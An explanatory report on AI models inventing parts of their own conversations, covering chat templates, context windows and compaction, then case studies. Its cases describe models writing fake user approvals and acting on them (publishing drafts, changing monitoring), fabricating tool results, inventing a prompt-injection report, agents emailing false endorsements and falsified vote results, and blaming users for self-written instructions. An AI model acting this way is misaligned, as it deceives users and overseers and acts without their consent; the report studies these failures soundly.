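# When language models invent parts of their own conversations: cases, causes and checks

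## What the record of an AI conversation contains and how an account of it can be false

A large language model is a program that continues text. In products such as ChatGPT and Claude, a person types a message in a chat window and the model writes the reply. Reporters quote these conversations, researchers use them as data, and users often ask the model itself for a summary or a cleaned-up transcript. These accounts can be wrong. They may include a question nobody typed or attribute one speaker's remark to the other.

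To tell whether a line is an error of this kind, you need to know what the user and the model exchanged. The chat window is a poor guide because the software usually stores more than it displays, and the model often works from only part of what is stored.

### How software turns a chat into one text

The software stores a chat as a list of messages, each with a role (who sent it) and some content. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a programmers' guide from a company whose software runs many openly available models, explains that every chat model works by continuing a sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. So before each reply, the software joins all the messages into a single text and puts role markers between them. These special pieces of text identify whether a passage came from the user, the model, a tool or the system (the operator's standing instructions).

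The marker conventions vary between models, even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which are chat versions of the same underlying model. Mistral-7B-Instruct's format puts a pair of instruction tags around each user message and leaves the replies untagged, while Zephyr-7B's labels every message with its speaker. After the last message, the software usually adds the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Hugging Face warns that if a programmer leaves this marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

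A "user" marker doesn't prove that a person typed what follows. In an early specification of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) explained that the application sets the role, and that the user role was for people's input but also served as "a catch-all for data" that the developer wanted the model to have.

The harness, the software that assembles a model's input and runs its tools, does most of this labelling. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. In an ordinary session, Codex inserts up to four messages ahead of the user's first message, and two of these have the role of user, although the user didn't type them. One gathers standing instructions from several sources, if there are any. The other states which folder the assistant is working in and which command shell the user has. If the folder changes during the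 session, Codex adds another user message to report the change.

Software can also add text to a message the user typed. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, which reproduces the April 2026 instructions for the Claude Opus 4.7 model, mentions a reminder for long conversations that Anthropic adds to the end of the user's message.

The model carries none of this over from one reply to the next. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* calls the back-and-forth of a chat window a "UI abstraction", an effect of the user interface, and Codex, as Bolin explains, sends the whole history again with every new message. Each message in that history, whether from the user, the model or a tool, is a turn. (Bolin himself counts differently: for him one turn runs from the user's message to the final answer, tool calls included. Turn numbers from two sources may not match.)

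### What the user does not see

Much of the text that reaches the model never appears in the chat window. The system prompt comes first and contains instructions from the company or developer that runs the service. Anthropic's *System prompts* page now explains that the company publishes only one version of its core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. In September 2026, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about these systems, asked Claude where it had got a section on ending conversations that the published prompt lacks. Claude answered that the section came from a series of extra blocks, including notes on memory and past chats, which depend on the features switched on in a session. This is the model's own account rather than a log, so the details are less reliable than the general picture, which Anthropic's page supports.

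With its memory settings on, the Claude app generates notes from a user's chat history and lets the model search old chats, so a detail in a reply may come from a different conversation.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models put this reasoning in an "analysis" channel and the answer in a "final" channel. OpenAI's guide to the message format tells developers not to show users the analysis channel, and normally to drop the reasoning from later input once the answer is complete, unless the model called a tool along the way. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's newer models keep earlier reasoning in their input by default, while for older ones the software removes it. When a model has a program open a file or search the web, the output also comes back as a separate message, and the user may see only what the model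 writes about it.

All of this must fit in the context window, which holds all the text the model can read as it writes, including the reply in progress. Many Claude models now have room for a million tokens, but long sessions with many tool calls can fill even that. The harness then replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction.

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes how a summary replaces the earlier messages in a long conversation. When the input passes a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default, the model writes a summary, and the software drops every message before it from later requests. Under the standard instruction, the model is told to include anything that would help it continue the task, such as the state of the work and the next steps, and is warned that the raw history may no longer be accessible. It is not told to preserve exact wording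 or note who said what, so a reader who treats the summary as a record of either will eventually make mistakes.

Developers have some choice in how much of a conversation is lost. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes ways to keep the most recent turns word for word. OpenAI's version of compaction returns an encrypted item that people are not meant to interpret, so a user cannot compare it with the messages it replaced. Other methods remove parts of the history without summarizing them. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes removing old tool results before the input reaches the model, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, part of the manual for its testing software, lists trimming the history as an option.

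### The log, the context window and the account

People loosely use "the conversation" to mean three things that need to be distinguished. The log is the record of messages that the software stored when it sent them. The context window holds whatever the model can read now. An account is any later retelling, such as an article, a report, a memory note or a cleaned-up transcript. A compaction summary is also an account, and the model relies on it as the conversation continues. The log can still contain messages that are no longer in the context window. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans*, the Claude app keeps the full chat history after summarising earlier messages.

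The example here is an invented chat of six turns. In turn 1 a user types, "can you check if budget.csv works for the trip, we have 900 euro i think". In turn 2 the model calls a tool to open the file, and turn 3 is the tool's result: train 310, hotel 420, food 150. In turn 4 the model writes, "The three items come to 880 euros, so the trip fits. There is no line for travel insurance." The user replies in turn 5, "hm ok. is the hotel one refundable", and in turn 6 the model answers, "The file doesn't say. Check the booking terms before you pay."

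That is the log, except for the system prompt. Now suppose the harness compacts the first four turns, though no real harness would do so this early. The summary might read: "User asked whether the trip fits a 900-euro budget. Read budget.csv, total 880. It fits." The model can still read turns 5 and 6 in full, but the summary omits the separate prices, the user's "i think" and the remark about insurance. If the user now asks who first mentioned insurance, the answer is in the log but no longer in the context window.

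Then somebody publishes an account: "A couple with 900 euros asked an assistant whether they could afford a trip. It found that they had 20 euros to spare and told them to check the hotel's terms." Most of this is right, but "a couple" is a guess based on the word "we" in the log. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) introduced the term "circumstantial inference" for a conclusion that a summary draws from indirect evidence in the dialogue, and argued that such inferences may be reasonable in open-ended conversation. Perhaps they are in a casual summary, but a reader who wants to cite the chat can't tell from the account which details were guessed.

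### Five ways to get it wrong

The same chat can illustrate five errors, each with one altered line.

| Error | Definition | Altered line |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted prompt | A user message appears though no user wrote it | Before turn 4, the user asks, "Is anything missing from the list?" |
| Misattribution | Real text goes to the wrong speaker | The user points out that the file has no line for travel insurance |
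| Tidying | The wording, order or content of a real exchange changes so that it reads more smoothly | Turn 1 becomes, "Could you check whether the trip fits our budget of 900 euros?" |
| Invented action or event | The account reports something that the log gives no sign of | After turn 5, the model looks up the hotel's cancellation policy |
| Denial | The account denies something that the log contains | "The assistant never mentioned insurance" |

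An inserted prompt can appear in a later account or in the session itself, as users of Anthropic's coding tool report in the forum thread *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*. Codex, by contrast, puts folder notices under the user's role by design. These cause an error only when a model or a writer presents them as the user's own words.

With misattribution, a search of the log will find the words under the other speaker. The two errors can also occur together. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) describes a model that gave itself an instruction and then insisted that Dwyer had given it.

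Tidying can change a message's meaning, even though it looks the most harmless of the five. The altered line drops the user's "i think", which removes the doubt about the one figure that "so the trip fits" depends on. Changing the order can also mislead, since moving the insurance remark to the end of the chat makes it look like a response to the user's worry about refunds.

Checking whether an action took place requires the tool messages, because the model's description of its own work is only another message it wrote. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which has a model audit conversations for false content, includes a worked example in which the tool returned a flight from London to Berlin and the assistant presented it as a flight to Paris. Someone who read only the assistant's messages would have no reason to suspect the error. A summary can add another error by treating what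 a speaker said he did as something that did happen. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in dialogue summaries, calls this "view-point distortion".

Leaving insurance out of an account makes it less complete. The account becomes a false denial only if it states that the subject never came up. After the compaction described above, a model that answered "I never mentioned insurance" would be making a claim about turns it could no longer read.

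The five categories overlap with those of *DIAL-SUMMER*, which also has speaker misattribution and wrong turn sequence, plus a general category, "extrinsic conversation", for a speaker credited with words from outside the dialogue. In chats with an AI, invented user messages are worth treating separately from invented replies, because a prompt affects what the reply after it shows about the model. In the log, the model brings up insurance unasked, which someone might cite as a sign that it looks beyond the literal task. If an account adds the user question "Is anything missing from the list?" just before, the same sentence becomes an answer to a leading question and is much weaker evidence. An invented message can also make a prompted reply look spontaneous. If a user told a model to imagine that it feared being switched off, and the account replaces that request with "How are you today?",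 the reply will look like an unprompted confession. The model's words are the same in the log and the account, so checking that the reply is quoted accurately will not reveal the problem.

### Where the category stops

These errors are unprompted in the sense that the user asked for a task or a faithful account, never for fiction. A model that writes a sample dialogue on request makes no such error. Requests in between need some judgement. For example, "make this chat readable" allows the model to correct spelling and arguably to shorten sentences, but not to add a question that the user never asked.

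A false statement about a conversation also does not establish deception, because deception depends on the model's aims. A model might falsely write "The assistant never mentioned insurance" because compaction had removed that turn from its context, or because hiding the turn served one of its goals. An investigator needs other evidence to call the statement deception, such as reasoning that records a plan to mislead, or tests in which the model makes the false statement only when it serves one of its goals.

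False statements about the outside world are another separate problem. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) notes that researchers usually classify hallucination, meaning fluent but false output, by how the output relates to its source or to world knowledge. The source for an account of a conversation is the log, and the account can be faithful to it even if the conversation was full of mistakes. Suppose the model had added up the prices wrongly in turn 4 and given 860 euros instead of 880. An account that reports 860 is accurate, while one that corrects the figure to 880 without noting the change misreports the conversation.

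## Prompts that appeared in live sessions though no user wrote them

An invented prompt in a published account misleads the reader, but in a live session the model may also do what the prompt asks. The fullest reports come from users of coding agents, which can run commands, edit files and publish work, often for long stretches while the user types nothing. These reports all date from 2026, and the only witness is usually the user who complained.

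### Claude Code answers for the user

Gareth Dwyer, a programmer, had been running Claude Code with its permission checks off since about June 2025 so that it could publish his websites to a live server without asking him. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes two sessions from late January.

In one session, Dwyer asked Claude for a local preview of an article he was writing and a list of its five worst typos or errors. Claude listed five. Then a message appeared that Dwyer had not typed: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." Claude published the draft with the errors still in it. When Dwyer asked whether it had really just done that, it answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed all five errors and published the article again.

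The surviving evidence is a screenshot. It shows the wording and order of the messages, but not which role the software had stored for the invented line, so it doesn't establish whether the model or the harness was at fault. Dwyer himself later became less sure about this.

In the other session, Claude had not finished a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again for the missing routes. The reply, which Dwyer didn't write either, thanked Claude, mentioned a captcha that "we" had solved, and called an $875 fare between Amsterdam and Johannesburg the best deal. It also said the user would look up the Paris route by hand. The search then stopped. Dwyer restarted it easily, and he doesn't mention challenging Claude about the reply. He published a screenshot of this session too.

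He calls the flight search the more benign of his two examples, and for him it was, but it could mislead a later reader of the session more badly because nothing looks wrong. The user appears to get a partial answer, say thanks and leave to do the rest himself, so a researcher counting satisfied users would include him.

In April, Dwyer wrote about the subject again, citing other people's cases. In one, a Reddit screenshot showed Claude writing "Tear down the H100 too" and then claiming that the user had given the instruction. An H100 is a costly Nvidia processor for AI work. Dwyer doesn't describe the task or the outcome, so the case adds little beyond a second example of the same denial.

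The case of a developer who goes by nathell is better documented, because nathell published the full transcript. Claude was translating nathell's program from Haskell to Clojure, another programming language, and asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" To commit is to save changes to a project's version history. Before nathell replied, several background commands finished or timed out, and the harness reported this to the model. Claude then wrote, "Yes, go ahead and commit! Great progress. The decodeFloat discovery was key." According to Dwyer, Claude treated this as the user's approval. nathell mentions no later exchange about who had written the line.

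Dwyer's caption for this case is slightly inaccurate. In it, Claude asks itself whether to commit and treats that as approval. In nathell's account, the approval is a separate line and includes a compliment. The caption omits that the model wrote the user's answer.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged a similar problem in the release notes for a version of Claude Code. It changed the notices about background tasks to state that no human input has occurred, so that the model does not act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* (2026) dates the release to about 7–8 July. The release notes give no number of incidents and name no case, but they describe what happened to nathell quite exactly.

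### Messages during unattended monitoring

Claude answered for Dwyer while he was at his desk. Edward James Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research and former member of a red team at the UK AI Security Institute, reported the same behaviour in sessions that nobody was steering. In the April thread *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, he wrote that he and another user, Puria, had seen it over a couple of days while Claude Code was monitoring training runs, repeatedly checking a run and then waiting before the next check.

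At some point between checks, Claude would send itself an unprompted message that began with "Human:". Some of these messages told it to change how it was monitoring the run, and it did. Young posted two examples, one from Claude Opus 4.6 and one from Opus 4.7. He doesn't report asking the model about them.

A commenter in the thread had encountered the problem with Opus 4.6 at the end of March and posted an excerpt from the session. Claude had asked whether to commit some work and update CLAUDE.md, the file that holds a project's standing instructions for the tool. A notice then arrived that a subagent (a second copy of the model working on a delegated task) had finished an experiment. The next line read, "Yes, please commit," followed by a request for a specific change to the project's default settings. Claude had opened one file when the user interrupted and said they hadn't typed that.

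Claude called the message strange, agreed that the user hadn't written it, and said it would disregard it and had made no changes, whereas in Dwyer's case it had blamed Dwyer. Both replies came after the fact from a model reading the same kind of transcript, so the one that agreed with the user is no better as evidence of where the message came from.

The excerpt and nathell's transcript follow nearly the same sequence. In both, Claude asks for permission to commit, the harness delivers a notice about background work, and the permission appears where the user's reply would have been. These are only two cases, but they come from different people working on different projects, and the resemblance is hard to attribute to chance. Anthropic's July change also applied to these notices.

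Another participant said the invented message resembled their own way of dictating. That would make such a message harder to spot on rereading, since people tend to recognise their own messages by how they sound. Claude could have picked up the style from the user's real messages, which were in its context window.

The thread also contains a worry that a model could invent a user who lets it skip a test, so that it no longer has to choose between following instructions and taking the shortcut. None of the reports shows a model gaining such an advantage. In the two commit cases, the invented user approved what Claude had just proposed, and in Dwyer's flight search, the invented user rejected a proposal. Young's monitoring messages would be the best place to look because the model changed its own instructions there, but he doesn't say whether the changes made its work easier.

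### Two faults in one Cursor session

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent that can run models from several companies. In the forum report *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026), a user describes a coding session from late May with Claude Opus 4.7. The agent had stopped and offered options A, B and C. The user had not chosen one, but a message in Chinese meaning "I choose B" then appeared. It carried the label "Human:", a date and time (27 May, 9:25 a.m.) and the tags that Cursor puts around a real user's message.

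The agent responded as if the choice were real. Similar text kept appearing, including "[Stop]" and a notice that the previous response had been interrupted and the model should continue from where it left off. The user's usage page showed several large requests to the model within a few minutes. The user said they weren't alleging an extra charge, only that the session had used some of their included quota, which by then was close to 92 per cent used.

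They asked the company about it rather than the model, and got the clearest explanation in any of these cases. A member of Cursor's staff confirmed two known bugs. The editor sometimes added the "interrupted" notice on its own, even after a complete reply, and the model then carried on. The model also sometimes wrote out the labels that mark a user's message, and because the software did not distinguish those labels from ordinary text, they could look like a message from the user. Together the two bugs created a loop, so the same session contained prompts inserted by the software and prompts inserted by the model, which looked alike to the user.

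This case also has the best record of the set for checking against the log. Besides screenshots and the usage page, the user gave a request ID, which the company can use to find the stored request. Outsiders can't look it up, but the staff reply thanked the user for it, and the user later wrote that the team had confirmed the contamination affected a whole session. Cursor paid about $30 in compensation, but the user said the money was never the point and stopped using the product.

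In a later reply, the staff member said the false interruption notices had become much less common in newer versions. The invented "Human:" blocks were still an open problem, with no date for a fix.

The invented message had a timestamp, down to the minute and the time zone. A model that has seen a few timestamped messages in its context can write another. A reader trying to sort real messages from invented ones might well trust the timestamp, because timestamps look like something only a computer's clock would add.

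### Invented results after cancelled tool calls

The commit cases involved a missing user reply, while the reports about Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code concern missing tool results. One of those reports also includes an invented user instruction.

Claude Code can run several tool calls in a batch. According to *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), when one call fails, the harness may cancel the others, and their results come back empty or with a cancellation notice. Opus 4.8 then sometimes writes the kind of output a successful call would return, such as a plausible command result or a tick and the word "done". The page links to issues that users filed in Claude Code's public GitHub repository. According to the title of one issue, the model "fabricates tool output (and even a user instruction)" when a batch is partly cancelled or seems empty. According to another,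 the model starts reporting results before parallel tasks have finished.

This is weaker evidence than the other cases. The page is a second-hand summary of the issues, and its author sells a handbook on this sort of failure. It doesn't quote the invented instruction or describe what Claude did in response or said when challenged. The author refers readers to the issues as the source of truth, and they are the better source to cite. The summary does identify a more specific trigger than any of the reports above, a missing tool result.

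Users in those issues reported that the invented results stopped, or became much rarer, when they went back to Opus 4.7. Switching to Opus 4.7 can't be a general fix for inserted prompts, since it was the model in the Cursor report and in one of Young's two examples.

In a related case, no prompt was inserted, but the setting was similar. Huber, in *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, describes a night when tool output really was unreliable and Claude produced a confident, detailed and false story about security and a broken channel. Huber points out that his operating manual for Claude was full of warnings about prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model, and that the faulty tools had supplied the idea of a broken channel. He acknowledges that he is theorising, because he can't see inside the model. Still, the invented "I choose B" was also built from material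 already in the session, since B was on the menu.

### The "see the below" episode

In late July, users found that they could trigger something similar by sending a message that seemed to be cut off. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral student in social psychology at the City University of New York who studies how chatbots reinforce delusions, spent several days collecting the results. Nicholls's essay *What Claude Saw Below* traces the first posts to 27 July and describes how the message "see the below —" spread from Twitter to LessWrong and Reddit. The first published version gave the date as 28 July, so anyone citing the start date will need to check which version they have.

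The message looks like the start of a request whose second half is missing. Claude Opus 5 first replied, sensibly, that nothing had arrived. When Nicholls regenerated the reply, Claude wrote a short, accurate biography of Nicholls's late father, Peter, who co-created the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. Nicholls couldn't recall telling Claude more about him than his name and profession.

Over the next few days Nicholls generated several hundred more responses from Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Some were written as user requests, including one for a darker version of a story about a duck who likes to swim, with the user's name at the end. One response was a whole dialogue between speakers labelled "Human" and "Assistant" about a paper Nicholls had written with their half-brother, the psychiatrist Tom Pollak. Another was a rejection letter from *The Lancet Psychiatry*, with a manuscript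 number, for a study Nicholls never ran.

Much of this came from the Claude app's memory notes, which Claude recombined. The results were hard to dismiss at a glance because the parts were often true. Nicholls has co-written a paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, so someone who checked the letter by looking for a link between author and journal would find one. In another output, "Luke" told Claude about a conversation with a GPT model. That conversation never took place, though its facts about Nicholls's life were basically right.

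Pollak noticed that this Luke didn't sound like the real one. Nicholls suspects that the notes record what they had talked about but not how they write. In the monitoring thread, where Claude had the actual messages to work from, a user had found the imitation of their style rather good.

These outputs led only to more text. Whenever Nicholls asked a follow-up question, the model's reply firmly attributed the previous output to Nicholls, who soon stopped asking. Sometimes the speaker changed near the end of a response, before Nicholls had asked anything. The new speaker was often an invented person named Luke, who presented everything above as a passage he had found or written and wanted an opinion on.

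Nicholls published dozens of the outputs, and other people's examples survive in an archive compiled by Abigail C. Thomas. The collectors chose which outputs to quote, and the experiment is now harder to repeat. Many users could never get it to work with memory switched on, and from 2 August Nicholls could no longer trigger the behaviour reliably in Opus 5. Nicholls thought Anthropic might have patched it, and wrote that the company had made no public comment.

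The texts looked so much like other people's prompts that many users thought they were. If those users were right, Claude was leaking private messages, including letters to Anthropic's own staff. Nicholls can't rule that out but considers it "vanishingly unlikely", for reasons that vary in strength.

The supposed users wrote like Claude, using words and phrases that Nicholls knew as its habits, such as "load-bearing" and "I keep circling". A real stranger would be unlikely to use them, although people who spend their days with Claude may pick up its vocabulary, and a single phrase in one message is weak evidence that Claude wrote it.

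Many outputs also contained details of Nicholls's life, which can't have come from a stranger's conversation. This is the strongest of the reasons, but it applies only to the personal outputs, which don't include the duck.

For the rest, Nicholls argues that a leak isn't needed to explain them. Models see many user messages in training, so they can write a new one just as they can write a new sonnet. That makes invention the simpler explanation, though a leak is still possible in a particular case. A reader's comment under the essay gives this some support. The reader had received one message signed by the Golden Gate Bridge and another from someone who claimed to be Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and tried hard to be believed.

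To show that a particular output was a leak, someone would have to find the person who wrote it. Without that evidence, a journalist who quotes the output as a real user's prompt is attributing it to someone who probably doesn't exist.

### How the cases differ

| Case | What came just before the invented text | What followed | What record survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | A finished list of errors | Claude published the draft | Screenshot |
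| Flight search | Claude's own question | The search ended early | Screenshot |
| nathell's translation | Claude's question, then notices about background commands | Claude took the line as approval | Published transcript |
| Training runs | A gap between two checks | Claude changed its monitoring | Two examples in a forum post |
| Interrupted commit | Claude's question, then a notice about a subagent | Claude opened a file before the user stopped it | Pasted excerpt |
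| Cursor | A menu of options | Repeated requests used up quota | Screenshots, usage page, request ID |
| Opus 4.8 | Empty or cancelled tool results | Claude reported results that no tool had produced | GitHub issues |
| "See the below" | A user message that seemed to break off | More text | Outputs quoted by users |

In most of these cases, something was missing at the point where the invented text appeared. The user's message was incomplete in the "see the below" episode, and the tool results were absent in the Opus 4.8 issues. In the flight search, both commit cases and the Cursor session, the model had asked for a decision and had not received one. The typo case fits less well and is better treated as an exception. Dwyer had asked for a list and Claude had delivered it, and he mentions no question or interruption before the order to deploy. A finished task is perhaps a kind of gap, since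 the user speaks next in most chats, but that reading can be stretched to cover almost any moment in a conversation.

The real-world consequences depended mostly on what the harness allowed. Dwyer had turned off the permission checks, so an invented sentence led Claude to publish a draft on the public web. Young's monitoring loop ran by itself, so nobody was there to stop a change before Claude made it. Nicholls was using a chat window, where the output could only be read. Readers told Dwyer that he and the Reddit user should have given Claude less access. He replied that this missed the point, and he is right that tighter permissions would not have stopped the model from writing the line, though they would have stopped it from publishing his article.

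Only the commenter in Young's thread clearly caught the invented message in time, because they were looking at the screen. Claude had already put Dwyer's draft online when he noticed. The Cursor user saw the strange messages as they came in but learned what they had cost only afterwards, from the usage page. In nathell's case, the invented answer might easily have been the one nathell would have given. A user who wanted the work committed and comes back to find it done has little reason to scroll up.

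Such cases rarely get reported, so the public reports can't show how often the error occurs. All of them come from people who noticed something wrong, minded enough to write it up and had somewhere to post it. Dwyer suggests that people notice only when the model "gives itself permission to do something bad". He saw the error several times in one day and then not again for months. Reactions on a GitHub issue (15 in early June for the one about the invented instruction) don't measure frequency either, because they count only the people who clicked. Nicholls's several hundred responses come closer to a sample, but they came from one account with one set of saved notes, and Nicholls doesn't say how many were ordinary.

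The reports are also almost all about Claude, but other models may have the problem too. Dwyer's articles and Young's thread were about Claude Code, so they drew replies from people who use it. Some of Dwyer's readers told him of similar trouble with other models, including on ChatGPT's website, often in conversations that had nearly filled the context window. One described Google's Gemini putting a question from the user into the middle of its own reply and then answering it. These readers mentioned the problem in passing and attached no transcripts. Nobody has published a comparison of models on this error, or the number of sessions in which it did not occur.

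## Invented conversations and actions in models' own reports and drafts

A user can scroll up through a live session and find an invented message among the real ones. Inventions in a report, an email or a draft are harder to spot, because the reader usually wasn't there for the test or conversation being described and has only the model's account of it.

In some known cases, the model had the true record in its context window or could have found it with one search, so missing information can't explain the error. In others, it could read only part of the record, or no record existed.

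### Claude's account of its own bad night

Huber's session with Claude Code is close to what a publisher has to worry about, because Claude first invented events and later told the story for publication. Huber was building a hobby app with two agents, Claude to write the changes and Codex to review them. In the early hours of Saturday 30 May 2026, Codex blocked a change to the project's documents. The change went in anyway, because Claude had sent the merge command in the same batch as the command to read Codex's verdict.

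At 2:37 a.m., while writing the description of a follow-up fix, Claude added a security note about a prompt injection that did not exist. Claude claimed it had come across the injection while editing a guide to the iOS app, and that the injection had tried to alter a setting in the version-control software. It added that it had checked the real file and executed nothing. Two minutes later, before the description went out, Claude searched for anything resembling the injection, found nothing and withdrew the note.

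At 2:51 Claude again told Huber about an injection attempt and asked how he wanted to proceed. This time Claude said the planted text was in a file of Codex's review output, and quoted a command from it. Huber chose to investigate, but then asked whether it was real. Claude searched the review files, found no match and said it had invented the whole thing.

The later account of the attack named a different file and added an exact command. Anyone with both versions could see that they disagreed, but Huber had been shown only the later one, which had the kind of precise, quotable detail that makes people believe a report.

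He then asked for a handover document so that he could start a fresh session, and said it must contain no hallucinations. In the draft, Claude wrote that a command had returned a long run of consecutive numbers starting at 404, but the command had returned an empty list. Claude noticed the error when it reread the draft at 3:01.

The correct information was available in every case. Two quick searches ruled out the injection. Huber suspects that the session's length and repeated compaction made the problem worse, but lost history hardly explains the error about the empty list, which Claude received and misreported in the same turn.

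Huber wrote an article about the night and let Claude narrate the central part in the first person. Claude also extracted the quotations from the transcript and, according to Huber, flagged one whose wording it couldn't verify. Huber had the log and could check the quotations. Readers get timestamps and excerpts, more than most accounts offer.

Even so, the article is inconsistent about who caught the errors. In the narrative, Claude withdrew the first note and corrected the handover document by itself, and Huber's question exposed only the repeated claim. The list of lessons near the end credits the human's "is this real?" with every catch. The discrepancy is small, and either Huber or Claude could have introduced it. But the lesson oversimplifies what happened, so a writer who cites the case should rely on the timeline.

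Huber reports no invented prompt in the article itself. The most embarrassing error for a publisher would be a model drafting a piece about a conversation and adding a question that the author later can't find in the log. This case isn't an example of that error, but it makes the error easy to believe, because Claude invented a detail in a document whose whole purpose was accuracy, minutes after admitting to the same fault.

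### Emails that contradicted the agents' own notes

The AI Village is a long-running experiment in which AI agents from several companies, each with its own computer and internet access, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* examines what the agents told outsiders. The team that runs the Village can read the agents' reasoning and memory notes as well as their emails, so the evidence is better than a user's screenshot.

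One goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that screens people for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International answered, sending separate rejections to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and that this showed it had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" their work, and that this counted as "social proof". Over the following emails the claim grew:

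- Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that Heifer had tested its loading speeds (o3, an OpenAI model in the Village, had done that), and at one point that the charity's Senior Director had tested it.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and added one or two other charities that were supposedly about to.
- Claude Sonnet 3.7 credited Heifer with praise for the tool's potential in addiction recovery programmes.
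- Opus 4.1 ended up with "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

Sonnet 4.5 had misread a polite letter, and most of the other agents had only its account of Heifer's view. Opus 4.1's error is harder to excuse, since it had received its own rejection and understood it. Tekofsky looked at Opus 4.1's memory notes, which the software puts into every prompt. On this subject, they contained only the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. The rejection was therefore in the prompt each time Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer had agreed.

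Tekofsky's best explanation is doublethink, meaning that the model held two contradictory beliefs and didn't notice. She found no stated intention to exaggerate in the Claude agents' reasoning. Perhaps the contradiction never came up, because a promotional email has an obvious place for an endorsement but none for a refusal. But that can't be the full explanation either, since neither of the two notes mentioned a global rollout.

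The agents' next campaign makes it less likely that Sonnet 4.5's misreading caused the problem, because no ambiguous letter was involved. They had built a daily puzzle game and were writing to games journalists and podcast hosts. Sonnet 4.5 claimed from the start to have followed one channel "for years". The other agents' emails were accurate at first but became inaccurate after roughly five to ten. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using the game as a warm-up. Sonnet 3.7 supplied testimonials from those teachers and user engagement figures. Its only visible reasoning about the figures was a plan to include "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance".

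Across both campaigns, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, and most contained something false. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. The Village has since told its agents not to send unsolicited email.

Tekofsky calls Gemini 2.5 Pro the most honest agent, partly because its seven emails were truthful. The Claude agents sent dozens of emails and had begun making false claims by about the seventh. GPT-5 also sent seven and made the same kind of false claims, so Gemini may deserve some credit, but the samples are too small and uneven to rank the models.

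The agents also misreported events inside the Village that any of them could check. o3 had been leading the work of organising an event, and human viewers urged the agents to hold a public vote on whether o3 should continue as leader. When somebody asked for the result, o3 announced one in its own favour without checking. Sonnet 3.7 then looked at the count and found that nine of the thirteen votes were against o3.

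A later incident in the same chat was a plain misattribution. *The Best Lack All Conviction* reconstructs it from the message times. At 10:29 one morning, Claude Opus 4.5 told the others about a reader's question on its blog. At 10:41, Sonnet 4.5 wrote "As I mentioned earlier" and described the same question as being on its own blog. It looked for the question there, and at 10:54 it reported that something was wrong. An account based on Sonnet 4.5's messages would describe the question accurately enough but misstate which model it was addressed to.

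### Sarah and the meeting with security

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes how the model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Claudius had tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not have fit in the model's context window.

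On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a Sarah at Andon Labs. Nobody of that name worked there. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight it claimed to have signed the original contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. By morning it was promising to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

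Employees objected that a language model can't wear a blazer. Claudius became alarmed and tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it worked out that the date was 1 April. Its internal notes described a meeting, which never took place, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled employees and went back to running the shop.

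Claudius invented a conversation, a signing and a meeting within about a day. The meeting is the most dangerous for anyone who later relies on its records. A reader could recognize the Evergreen Terrace address as fictional and check a staff list for Sarah. But Anthropic's security team exists, and Claudius had been trying to contact it, so the entry about the meeting fits the surrounding events and appears to explain them. Anthropic's follow-up on the shop recapped the episode in one sentence and included the blazer, the detail people tend to remember.

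Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the episode, and it doesn't attribute it to the context window. Claudius couldn't hold the whole history in context, so it could not have reread every exchange with Andon Labs to check whether Sarah was in it. But that limit doesn't explain the security meeting well. Claudius invented the meeting within hours of the emails that supposedly led to it, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that those emails had already left the context window.

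The set-up was also partly deceptive. Claudius was told that it was communicating by email when it was using Slack, and the wholesaler it dealt with was actually Andon Labs. Anthropic mentions that Claudius discovered some of this. Claudius therefore had good reason to doubt its instructions, which makes it an odd test case for ordinary office work.

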